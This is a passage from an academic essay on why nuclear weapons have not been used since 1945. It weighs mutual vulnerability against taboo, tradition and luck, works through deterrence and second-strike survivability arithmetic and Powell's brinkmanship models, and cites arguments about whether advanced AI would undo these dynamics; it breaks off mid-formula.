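# Mutual vulnerability as the explanation of nuclear non-use, and whether advanced AI creates a counterpart between the United States and China

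## Eighty-one years without nuclear use, and what might explain it

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The most familiar explanation for this non-use is mutual vulnerability, which means that each of two rivals can destroy the other's society whatever the other does first. A nuclear attack on the rival would then be suicidal, so leaders who want their country to survive need no moral rule to hold them back. Political scientists have argued over this explanation for decades, and it now also figures in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some strategists think AI could let a state find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, and so end mutual vulnerability. Others think the race to build advanced AI will leave the United States and China vulnerable to each other in a similar way.

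### The record

"Use" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), counts any dropping or launching of a nuclear weapon except in a test. Governments have relied on nuclear weapons since 1945 to deter attacks, make threats and reassure allies, but none of that counts as use.

Many informed people expected the period of non-use to be short. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped found the theory of deterrence, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that nobody seemed to find the forecast extravagant. He described non-use as "the most spectacular event of the past half century".

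Non-use is striking partly because there were so many weapons, nearly 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s. Arsenals are far smaller now, though more states have them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. It estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States are gradually dismantling the rest. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China has about 620 and is adding more. No agreement has limited the two largest arsenals since February 2026, when the New START treaty between Washington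 and Moscow expired.

Leaders have had occasions to use nuclear weapons since 1945. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* identifies twelve cases, including the bombings of 1945, in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it. A separate count lists thirteen close calls, in which a weapon nearly detonated by accident or without authorization.

### First strikes, second strikes and the forces that survive

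Deterring an opponent means threatening harm that outweighs whatever the opponent hopes to gain. The difficulty with nuclear threats is that an enemy might launch a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the weapons before anyone can fire them. A first strike is the extreme form of counterforce, which means aiming at an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems instead of its cities. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. Strategists call that capability "secure" or "assured" when no attacker can expect to eliminate it.

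Two rivals with secure second-strike forces are mutually vulnerable, a situation known during the Cold War as mutual assured destruction, or MAD. D'Ambruoso (2023) writes in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* that the "loser" of a nuclear war could still hit the "winner" back with damage that no country would accept. Nuclear revolution theory concludes from this that mutual deterrence reduces both the pressure to compete and the likelihood of war, as Avey (2023) summarizes it in *Just Like Yesterday?*.

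Extended deterrence is the threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally. It is harder to make believable because the protector would be risking its own cities to defend another country's. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to protect Paris, and France built its own nuclear weapons.

Submarines make the American nuclear arsenal hard to destroy in a single attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the Navy has fourteen submarines that carry long-range nuclear missiles. Two are in overhaul, and the other twelve can carry around 1,000 warheads, or roughly eighty each. An attacker that found and sank eleven would still face about eighty warheads on the twelfth, which is why the Pentagon has called submarines "the most survivable leg" of the American force.

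The Air Force has 450 missile silos, 400 with missiles inside. An attacker knows where they are, so they rely on reinforcement and their large number for protection. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, which argues for keeping these missiles, says that a silo can withstand anything short of multiple high-yield strikes. Targeting each silo with two warheads would take 900 warheads, more than China's stockpile.

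Russia and China also put missiles on vehicles. A mobile launcher has little armour, so it survives by moving. An attacker who finds one in a satellite photograph can destroy it only if it is still there when the warhead arrives. China is now combining several of these methods. It has mobile missiles, has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and may be sending warheads to sea on a submarine that patrols almost continuously. Kristensen and Korda think the few warheads China may have deployed, paired with the early-warning system it is developing, would strengthen its second strike.

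All of this protection depends on what an attacker can see and hit. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that new technology is making arsenals harder to hide and protect.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace may have any of these claims in mind:

- Rivals with second-strike forces do not use nuclear weapons on each other.
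- Rivals with second-strike forces do not fight major conventional wars with each other.
- No nuclear-armed state uses the weapons on anyone.

The deterrence account is strongest on nuclear use between mutually vulnerable rivals. A leader who considers attacking such a rival would also suffer the retaliation, and no such rivals have used nuclear weapons against each other. But the record includes fewer relevant cases than "nine states, eighty-one years" suggests. Nine states form thirty-six pairs, and most of those pairs, such as Britain and France, have no dispute that could plausibly lead to war. Even between the superpowers, mutual vulnerability took time to develop. Lieber and Press date the point at which neither side could carry out a truly effective disarming strike to the mid-1960s. Assured retaliation by both sides therefore cannot explain roughly the first twenty years of non-use,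 although fear of some Soviet retaliation may have mattered well before the mid-1960s.

Mutual vulnerability explains the absence of conventional war between the major powers less directly. A leader who starts such a war runs only some risk of a nuclear exchange, so the explanation depends on the fear of escalation. The absence of war may also have other causes. Tannenwald points out that it coincided with a world divided between two superpowers and a Europe split into spheres that both sides accepted in practice. The political scientist John Mueller goes further, arguing that major war was becoming obsolete among industrial countries from the First World War onward and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to this. If Mueller is right, the absence of major war also explains much of the absence of nuclear use, because the great powers rarely fought the kind of war in which they might have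 used nuclear weapons.

Nuclear-armed states do sometimes fight. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, with Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this a rare instance of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes it as the first large-scale aerial combat and exchange of missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. One can reply that a few days of fighting is not a *major* war, but the claim then depends heavily on what counts as major.

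Mutual vulnerability is least able to explain the broadest claim, that nuclear states do not use the weapons against anyone. Goddard and Larkin (2025) observe in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that MAD applies only between nuclear-armed states, and most countries have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear state might still hold back from attacking them out of self-interest, because the victim could have a nuclear-armed ally or because the attack could set a precedent that makes nuclear use more likely in later crises. These reasons differ from the certainty of one's own destruction, and The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* (2015) therefore judges deterrence an incomplete answer. Tannenwald also looks for evidence of a moral norm in cases of restraint towards opponents that could not retaliate.

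Mutual vulnerability may have kept Washington and Moscow from attacking each other and still explain only part of the eighty-one years without nuclear use.

### The rival explanations, and how each could fail

Four other explanations compete with deterrence or supplement it.

Tannenwald argues that a nuclear taboo, a shared moral prohibition, has stigmatised nuclear weapons as unacceptable, so leaders hold back even where use would bring a military advantage. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, instead describes a tradition of non-use, which states keep up largely because breaking it would damage their reputation. Paul argues that this tradition cannot be a true taboo when governments openly plan for cases in which they would break it. Another possible explanation is that nuclear weapons have seldom been militarily useful, because conventional forces could do the job without the fallout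 or the diplomatic damage. The last explanation is that some of the close calls ended well by luck. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns against overconfidence in leaders' ability to control nuclear crises.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Tannenwald presents the taboo as a necessary but incomplete explanation and grants that luck played a part. D'Ambruoso, who defends the theory of the nuclear revolution, credits a combination of mutual vulnerability, fear of uncontrolled escalation and a tradition of non-use. The weight given to each explanation still matters a great deal, because they imply different things about what would end the record of non-use.

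If fear of retaliation is the main reason nuclear weapons have not been used, restraint should fail where that fear is missing. Bunn describes the situations in which a leader might deliberately choose nuclear use: against a non-nuclear state that has no nuclear ally, against a state whose forces look vulnerable enough to destroy, or in a limited strike that the leader does not expect to bring devastating retaliation. Preventing nuclear use would then depend on keeping both sides' arsenals survivable and their threats believable, and public revulsion would matter little.

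A taboo against nuclear use could hold even if arsenals became vulnerable to attack. It could also collapse while they remained secure, if leaders came to power who had never absorbed it or if someone used a nuclear weapon and gained from it. Schelling thought no one could know what would happen after the taboo was broken. The horror of Hiroshima might be repeated and strengthen the prohibition, or the weapons might prove militarily effective.

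Paul's tradition is more fragile, since it lasts only while circumstances favour it. In 2010, Paul already saw it as a bad sign that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they would consider nuclear use. A tradition that depends on reputation also gives little protection against a government that does not care about its reputation.

If nuclear weapons have gone unused because they were too inaccurate and destructive, then more precise, lower-yield weapons raise the risk of use. The warhead on an American silo-based missile has a yield equal to 300,000 tons of TNT and an estimated accuracy of 120 to 200 metres. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set to a yield as low as 300 tons and may land within five metres of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite calculations by Lieber and Press that an attack on China's missile silos with the older weapons would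 kill three to four million people, and that precision weapons might reduce the deaths to as few as 700.

Goddard and Larkin show that even explanations based on deterrence disagree about how smaller, cleaner and more precise nuclear weapons affect restraint. If leaders hold back because nuclear war would be so terrible, these weapons make nuclear use more likely because they are less destructive. If deterrence depends on credibility, meaning whether the other side believes the threat, they strengthen restraint, because a weapon that a president might really order into use deters better than one that would kill millions. Moral explanations also disagree, since a taboo on all nuclear weapons would cover the precise ones too, whereas a norm against killing civilians might permit them.

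If non-use is a matter of luck, we can predict how likely it is to last for a given time, but not which conditions would end it. If the chance of nuclear use were the same every year, *p*, the chance of 81 years without any would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹. That is 92 per cent for an annual risk of one in a thousand, 44 per cent for 1 per cent, and under 2 per cent for 5 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against anything like Snow's near-certainty of nuclear use within a decade. But it does very little to distinguish a world in which nuclear use is almost impossible from one that runs a 1 per cent risk every year and has so far been moderately lucky. Bunn warns that even a one-in-a-thousand annual risk would give nearly a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use over a century.

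## The argument that retaliation makes nuclear use suicidal

Soon after the Second World War, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, described them as weapons of aggression, surprise and terror. The strategist Bernard Brodie replied in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that the bomb favours an aggressor only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation, since an attacker gains little by destroying the other side's cities if it loses its own a few hours or days later.

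Put together from Brodie and the writers who followed, the argument has five premises:

1. Each of two rivals can destroy the other's society without first defeating its armed forces.
2. Neither can prevent this by striking first, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive.
3. A leader considering a nuclear attack expects the victim to retaliate, or at least sees a good chance of it.
4. Nothing the leader could gain from the attack would be worth that retaliation.
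5. The leader wants their own country to survive, and can expect it to survive if they do not attack.

Therefore the leader does not attack.

The argument has no premise about the people who would die on the other side. A leader who cared nothing for them would reach the same decision, and in that sense self-interest is enough to produce it.

### Destruction without victory

Earlier wars had also killed on an enormous scale. Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that by August 1945 the United States could have exterminated Japan's population without nuclear weapons, given the time and the will. Nuclear weapons made such killing faster and made it possible before victory. In the First World War, the German army could not reach most French civilians until it broke through the Allied lines, and by then it would have been winning. Only the victor could do as it pleased with the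 enemy's people, and confidence in victory made some leaders eager to fight. A country with nuclear missiles can strike the enemy's civilians without first defeating its army. Victory, in Schelling's words, "is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy", and it does not protect the victor from being hurt.

The idea that mutual punishment would keep the peace is older than the bomb, and it had a poor record before 1945. Schelling quotes a November 1934 speech in which Winston Churchill argued that if two powers could do each other equal and hideous damage by some method of war, probably neither would use it. Churchill admitted he could not prove this in theory. By 1940 Germany was bombing London, and the Allies later bombed Germany in the same way. Conventional bombs hurt people too slowly to decide the war in Europe, and governments found they could carry on under them. For mutual punishment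 to keep the peace, the damage has to far exceed anything a war could win. Brodie thought atomic bombs met this standard, because even a victorious attacker would suffer destruction "incomparably greater than that suffered by any defeated nation of history".

Whether an attacker would suffer retaliation depends on which of the enemy's nuclear weapons survive the first strike. Schelling writes that two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but only the slower one dies. If nuclear weapons could suddenly destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, they would be ideal for starting a war.

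Robert Jervis therefore put second-strike capability at the centre of the theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which opens with the claim that no one can win an all-out nuclear war. Several scholars reread the book thirty years later for Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, including Charles Glaser, whose *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990) is another standard work of the school. Glaser highlights Jervis's remark that "MAD is a fact, not a policy". The superpowers were in that condition whatever their war plans, because each could do about as much damage after absorbing an attack as by striking first.

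Kenneth Waltz and McGeorge Bundy thought deterrence required less. Waltz's *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) calls nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that offers security at reasonable cost. Goddard and Larkin recount that Waltz considered the folly of provoking nuclear retaliation so obvious that "complicated calculations are not required", and thought the mere possibility of retaliation would deter. He expected this of every government, however bad its reputation, writing in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that the effect of having the weapons "overwhelms the character of the states that possess them". Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called nuclear weapons an "existential" deterrent, meaning that their existence alone dissuades an attacker. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear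 Weapons*, he held in 1978 that the United States could defend itself with much less than parity or the arsenals of mutual assured destruction.

Jervis also made broader predictions from mutual vulnerability, including that crises would be rare, that neither side would press its advantages to the limit, and that it would matter little who had more weapons. Critics have mostly attacked these predictions rather than the claim about nuclear war itself, because nuclear states kept competing as if superiority mattered. Avey reviewed four recent books by sceptics of the theory and found that they concede that nuclear war between nuclear-armed states is unlikely.

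### When a first strike would pay

An expected-value calculation shows how confident an attacker would have to be. Let *p* be the chance of retaliation, as the attacker sees it. Let *G* be the gain from a first strike that meets no retaliation, *L* the loss if retaliation comes, and *V* the value of staying at peace. A first strike pays only if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > *V*

which is the same as

*p* < (*G* − *V*) / (*G* + *L*).

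If peace is worth zero and a successful attack is worth 1, an attacker who expects retaliation to be ten times as bad as success would be good gains from attacking only if the chance of retaliation is below about 9 per cent. The limit falls to just under 1 per cent if retaliation would be a hundred times as bad, and to about 0.1 per cent if it would be a thousand times as bad. Brodie had said much the same without the algebra. He wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact". The threat does not have to be certain, as long as retaliation is likely enough or the attacker believes that it is.

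The formula assumes a leader who can make this comparison and who has something to lose. Brodie did not rule out that "irresponsible or desperate men" would again rule powerful states, but hoped that their military supporters, at least, would no longer think they could attack at little loss to themselves. Waltz dismissed the worry that attackers might not understand the danger. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes, he mocks advocates of missile defence for imagining enemies who are clever enough to calculate the effect of future American defences but "too dumb to understand the risks" of an attack that could destroy them. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects leaders to be routinely stupid, but it does not address a leader who expects to lose power and life anyway, for whom *L* is no longer much larger than what they are about to lose.

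A larger limit is that the inequality applies only to a deliberate nuclear attack. A self-interested leader could accept it completely and still take a step that carried a small risk of nuclear war, which is the basis of brinkmanship. With the gain at 1 and the loss at 100, a move that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe has an expected loss of only 0.1. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a history of the Cold War's nuclear dangers, argues that American, Soviet and other leaders repeatedly and knowingly ran such risks for political goals.

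### How many weapons have to survive

Planners tried to quantify the chance of retaliation. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) described somewhat sarcastically how they decide what losses the enemy would find unacceptable, work out how many weapons must arrive to inflict them, allow for duds, misses and launchers lost to the attack, "add a safety factor, and presto!" The article warns that the uncertainties are vast.

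Suppose an attacker can destroy each weapon with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all *N* weapons is then *r*ᴺ, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *r*ᴺ. If the attacker is 98 per cent reliable against each of 100 weapons, the chance that at least one survives is about 87 per cent. With only 20 weapons and 99 per cent reliability, that chance falls to about 18 per cent.

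Even 18 per cent is far above the 1 per cent limit for a loss of 100. To get below that limit, the attacker would need to be about 99.95 per cent reliable per weapon against the small arsenal and 99.99 per cent against the large one. Allowing for duds changes little. If each surviving weapon has an 80 per cent chance of reaching its target, the chance that the 100-weapon state lands at least one falls from 87 to 80 per cent.

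Destroying a society takes more than one warhead, though. Glaser estimates that a retaliating state would have to hit between tens and a few hundred targets. An arsenal of 100 that loses 98 per cent has two weapons left on average, enough to ruin two cities but not for mutual assured destruction as Jervis and Glaser understand it. Each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War, so an attack that destroyed 98 per cent of them would have left about 200. This is why Glaser says the attacker has to destroy "an extraordinarily high percentage" of the force.

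The weak point in the sum is the assumption that each weapon survives or dies independently. Weapons share bases, submarines, communication links and commanders, so one successful blow can remove many of them. The effect is large even when the chance of losing any particular weapon stays the same:

| Arsenal | Chance of destroying each weapon | How the losses are related | Chance that at least one survives |
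|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weapons | 98% | Independent | 87% |
| 100 weapons | 98% | Ten groups of ten, each group lost or saved together | 18% |
| 100 weapons | 98% | All lost or saved together | 2% |
| 20 weapons | 99% | Independent | 18% |

A hundred weapons on ten bases can therefore be about as easy to eliminate as twenty weapons in twenty separate places. The twelve available American missile submarines carry roughly 1,000 warheads but make up only twelve targets. If the attacker can cut the links that the order to retaliate must pass through, there may be even fewer targets.

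Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, thought Western experts were far too relaxed about such weaknesses. Wohlstetter (1959) argued that owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. RAND's version of the essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, criticises "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", meaning plans of attack that only bumbling or cooperative Soviet leaders would choose. A competent attacker would look for the failures that disable many weapons at once.

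Yet an attack that exploits a shared weakness, by jamming one network or tracking every submarine by one method, fails broadly if the method does not work, and nobody can rehearse it against a real enemy. An attacker who is 95 per cent sure the method will work, and expects a perfect result if it does, still faces a 5 per cent chance that the enemy will retaliate with much of its arsenal intact. With a loss of 100, that chance is five times too high. Waltz's confidence in small arsenals rests more on doubts of this kind than on the number of weapons.

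### Doubt deters in calm, assurance deters in a crisis

So far the value of peace has been zero. In a crisis it may be far below zero, because a leader who holds back might be attacked anyway. If *q* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, and an enemy strike would cost the same *L*, then waiting is worth −*qL*. A first strike now pays if

*p* < (*G* + *qL*) / (*G* + *L*).

When the loss is a hundred times the gain, a leader does better to strike first roughly whenever retaliation looks less likely than the attack he fears. In the arsenal of 20 weapons, at least one survives 18 per cent of the time. That chance is too high to justify a first strike in calm conditions, but a leader who puts the chance of an imminent enemy attack above about 17 per cent would do better to strike first. The real temptation would be stronger, since one or two surviving warheads do less damage than twenty.

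Assured retaliation removes this temptation. If retaliation is certain and just as destructive whoever goes first, striking first brings the loss *L* for certain, while waiting brings *L* at worst and possibly no loss. Even a leader who is nearly convinced that an attack is coming has no reason to start the war. Jervis's demanding standard therefore removes a reason to strike first that Waltz's looser one leaves in place. D'Ambruoso's *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!* also leaves the fear of being struck first as the main danger. It argues that nuclear war between states that can retaliate begins only through a self-fulfilling prophecy, when one side becomes convinced that the other will attack very soon.

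The looser standard covers more of the historical record, including years before the mid-1960s when retaliation was not yet assured on both sides. Uncertain retaliation could have deterred an unprovoked American attack in those years, but it gives much less reason to think that the crises of the time were safe.

Neither standard covers the American nuclear monopoly, which ended with the Soviet test of 1949. Brodie listed monopoly first among the situations in which an aggressor would have least to fear. He thought the United States was relying during this period on its reputation for benignity and its "conspicuous weariness of war" to calm other powers. He also predicted that a state able to use the bomb without fear of substantial retaliation would find aggression more attractive, which matters for every later case in which the opponent could not retaliate.

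### Cost and credibility

The chance of retaliation depends on whether the victim's weapons survive and whether its leaders then decide to use them. The second is less certain than it looks. Schelling notes that a threat to kill a hundred million people may discourage an attack, but carrying it out afterwards is "useless in stopping" the attack. A leader who has already lost cities saves nobody by retaliating, and may lose more.

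Self-interest explains the attacker's restraint, but it may not explain the retaliation the attacker fears. The argument still holds because the attacker only has to expect retaliation, which can come from anger, orders that leaders gave in advance or a wish to punish. Schelling observes that in the excitement and fatigue of war, revenge is one of the few satisfactions people can savour. In *The Art of Commitment*, he adds that the harm a threat would do to the side making it "need not make a critical difference" if the other side believes the threat.

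Goddard and Larkin object that recent research conflates cost and credibility under the name of rational deterrence. Waltz and Bundy emphasized cost, while the strategists Herman Kahn and Colin Gray emphasized credibility. Kahn and Gray argued that the United States needed defences because a country that could limit its own losses would make more believable threats. Anyone who thinks peace depends on both sides being vulnerable would see those defences as dangerous.

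President Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" threatened enormous damage, but critics said the threat was not credible because, in a crisis, it left the United States to choose between surrender and suicide. Experts later found it easy to believe that China would retaliate for an attack on its mainland, but worried that too few of its long-range missiles would survive for the threat to deter an attack.

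The political scientist Robert Powell argues that a larger possible loss can make up for a less credible threat, because a small risk of a large disaster is enough to deter. If at least one weapon survives 87 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, and the attacker thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the victim would use it, the chance of retaliation is still nearly 9 per cent. That is about nine times the limit for a loss of 100. If the attacker puts the victim's willingness at 1 per cent, the chance of retaliation falls to 0.9 per cent, just below the limit, and deterrence fails. It is hard to imagine a government thinking its rival so unlikely to retaliate for the destruction of the rival's own cities. It is easier to imagine when the attack is on the rival's ally, so the argument is much weaker for extended deterrence.

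### Whether a norm is needed

The claim that no norm is needed means that fear of retaliation would have been sufficient to keep mutually vulnerable rivals from attacking each other with nuclear weapons, even if nobody had objected on moral grounds. Moral objections could also have had an effect, because people can have two reasons for not doing something, each of which would have stopped them.

Both deterrence and the norm against nuclear use probably restrained Washington and Moscow. D'Ambruoso calls the two a "double proof" against nuclear use and notes that both inhibitions can exist in the same government, or in the same person. Tannenwald writes in Gavin's roundtable that the theory of the nuclear revolution holds up on the most important fact of the nuclear age, that no one has used the weapons since 1945. A strong taboo also predicts that fact, so we cannot tell from decades of non-use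 between the superpowers which cause was responsible.

When a nuclear-armed state refrains from using nuclear weapons against a country that cannot retaliate, its restraint is evidence that fear of retaliation does not explain every case of non-use. That fear could still have been enough to prevent nuclear use between Washington and Moscow, because restraint can have different causes in different cases.

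A nuclear attack by a leader who expected devastating retaliation would directly refute the claim that the threat of retaliation is sufficient to prevent nuclear use. The claim would also be weakened if documents showed that a government judged a rival's retaliation unlikely or bearable, saw a military advantage in striking first, and held back because its leaders thought the act was wrong. In that case, the norm against nuclear use would have prevented the attack when fear of retaliation did not.

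The argument would be supported by cases in which leaders had no moral inhibition about using nuclear weapons, faced a rival that could retaliate, and still did not attack. D'Ambruoso thinks the theory's critics have supplied plenty of such cases by documenting how many officials planned to fight and win nuclear wars. Like Waltz, d'Ambruoso holds that deterrence can work on leaders who don't believe in it. But an official who rejected the doctrine of mutual vulnerability may still have been horrified by the thought of killing millions, so a war plan is poor evidence that its author had no moral inhibition.

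Changes over time might better separate fear of retaliation from moral objections, by showing whether governments' readiness to consider a first strike followed the vulnerability of the rival's arsenal or changes in moral opinion. Records of private discussions can show which objection changed a decision, although a leader with both reasons may voice only the one that colleagues will respect. Experiments can vary the threat of retaliation and the moral information separately, which rarely happens in real cases, but the participants' countries are not at risk.

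## Models of nuclear threats when neither side can win

Mutual vulnerability gives two leaders a reason not to start a nuclear war, but it doesn't settle their disputes. If a leader threatens to destroy a rival's cities unless it gives up an island, the rival has little reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would lead to the destruction of the leader's own country. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) also asks why either side would ever get its way by making such a threat. If each side can make the other lose more from any conflict than it could gain, the two threats should cancel out.

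### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war on purpose can still credibly threaten to begin a blockade, a mobilisation or a small war that might turn into a nuclear war without anyone choosing it. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

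History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's example of two climbers arguing while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump. But one can step closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both, and the other may give in before anyone slips.

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) reviews several ways states can slip into nuclear war. A warning system may report an attack that isn't happening. Soldiers may misread a map or go further than their government wants. Conventional strikes may damage the communication links behind the enemy's nuclear forces, so that the enemy fears losing its ability to retaliate and acts while it still can.

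Brinkmanship means using this shared danger to pressure an opponent. Powell argues that a leader can dread each risky step and still take it because backing down seems worse. He is replying to some historians and political scientists who read the theory as saying that leaders are eager to run risks, and who therefore treat real leaders' caution as evidence against it.

### How much risk a stake is worth

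Powell modeled Schelling's idea as a game between two states. The chance of an accidental nuclear war rises until one of them backs down. Each state decides only how long to hold out, and therefore how much risk to accept. The crisis ends when one side concedes or war breaks out.

Suppose a state gains *V* by prevailing, gets nothing by conceding and loses *D* in a disaster. If running a risk *r* were certain to bring victory, the state's expected payoff would be (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*. That is at least as good as conceding as long as

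*r* ≤ *V* / (*V* + *D*).

Powell calls this limit the state's resolve. With *D* at 1,000, a state with a stake of 20 would accept a risk of about 2 per cent, and a state with a stake of 10 about 1 per cent. Conceding often brings a loss of its own. If that loss is *C*, the limit becomes (*V* + *C*) / (*V* + *D*), so a state with a stake of 20 that would lose 100 by conceding would accept a risk of nearly 12 per cent.

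When both states know who has more resolve, Powell expects no crisis. The state with the stake of 10 knows that its opponent will tolerate more danger, so it does better to concede now than to run some risk and concede later anyway. Even when two states have equal power to destroy each other, therefore, the one that cares more about the dispute can usually get its way.

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to accept more risk wins, but both sides bear the risk created before the loser quits. A side that is sure to lose therefore should not bid.

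### Why some risk of war remains

Crises occur in Powell's model because leaders do not know how much resolve the other side has. A leader cannot prove great resolve by announcing it, because a leader with very little would make the same announcement.

A small version of the game shows where the danger comes from. Suppose each side's stake is equally likely to be 10 or 20, each side knows only its own stake, and each side still loses 1,000 in a disaster. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. In the symmetric equilibrium, a side with a stake of 10 gives up at an unpredictable moment before the risk reaches 0.7 per cent, while a side with a stake of 20 holds out at least until then.

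| Stakes of the two sides | Who prevails if there is no disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Either | 0.2% |
| 10 and 20 | The side with 20 | 0.3% |
| 20 and 20 | Either | 1.7% |

The risk averages about 0.6 per cent across all possible pairings and is highest when both sides care a great deal. Each stays in partly because the other might have a stake of only 10, and by the time they learn otherwise they have already run much of the risk. Both sides in this example are rational and judge the odds correctly.

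In Powell's fuller version, a state's resolve can take any value, and each side thinks the other's is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It stops well short of its limit because holding out longer improves its chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Powell chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate the danger in any real crisis.

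The risk is highest when neither side can tell which of them is more resolute, and Powell concludes that missile defence can therefore raise it. A defence with effectiveness *e* cuts the expected loss from an attack from *D* to (1 − *e*)*D*, so the defended state will accept more risk. With a stake of 10 and a defence that is 80 per cent effective, the acceptable risk rises from about 1 per cent to nearly 5. Suppose the United States builds such a defence against a small nuclear state that clearly cares more about their dispute. Washington now presses harder, and it becomes less obvious who will back down. In Powell's calculations, the chance that a nuclear weapon hits the United States rises as the defence improves and falls only once the defence is very good. This happens even though American leaders know exactly how well the defence works, because they accept a higher risk in return for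 getting more of what they want.

### The side that cares more can still lose

Even when both stakes are known, the game also has equilibria in which the less resolute side wins. In the example with stakes of 10 and 20, if the state with 20 is convinced that its opponent will never back down, it does best to concede immediately. The opponent, expecting this, loses nothing by standing firm, so each state is responding sensibly to the other.

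There is also an equilibrium in which both sides quit at random. Oddly, the state with 20 gives up first about two-thirds of the time. The state with 10 needs a high chance that its opponent is about to quit to make staying in worthwhile, so the opponent has to quit more often. The chance of disaster is about 0.7 per cent, even though each side knows the other's stake.

Powell's earlier models, in which states bargain in a sequence of moves, also produced surprising results. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable.

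Schram and Kenkel's *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* looks for results that hold across many different bargaining games, so that its conclusions depend less on the exact order of moves. It finds that more resolute states generally take greater risks and do better in brinkmanship. The pattern weakens when states can also compete by other means, such as limited military action, because a state that cares more may put more effort into those means and choose less risky measures. This suggests that resolve usually helps but does not necessarily decide the outcome.

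All of these models treat a state as a single calculating player. McDermott argues that chance also enters through leaders, who differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience. A leader cannot know what the other leader is thinking or feeling, and two leaders with the same interests may react differently to the same event. This adds to the uncertainty about resolve and makes it less safe to assume that each side will stop when its calculations favor stopping.

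### Wrestling matches and auctions

The political scientist James Fearon uses the auction comparison to describe how nuclear weapons changed conflict between major powers. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that advanced AI is unlikely to undo these changes. He likens conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which a stronger wrestler can throw a weaker one who cares far more about winning. Between nuclear powers, the side losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on conventional strength.

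Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and about 7 per cent that of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, a country in that position would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. Now an invader would have to believe that it cared more about removing Kim Jong Un than Kim cares about staying in power. The same reasoning makes Fearon cautious about peace in general, because the risk of nuclear war rises with the stakes, and some disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, matter a great deal to both sides.

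The contrast is slightly overstated, because military strength still affects the auction. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, points out that standard models assume that military strength plays almost no role. In some real crises, leaders had to choose between using more force to improve their chances and using less to limit the nuclear risk. When Powell added this choice to the game, the more likely the defender was to have greater resolve, the less force the challenger used. *Threading the Needle* (2025) builds on this trade-off, arguing that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a conventional operation that would succeed without raising the danger beyond what the state will tolerate.

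Schram's model leads to a less reassuring form of the trade-off, because the nuclear risk depends on how long the fighting lasts. Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. Evenly matched armies take longer to reach a result, so the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*np*(1 − *p*) / [*np*(1 − *p*) + *α*],

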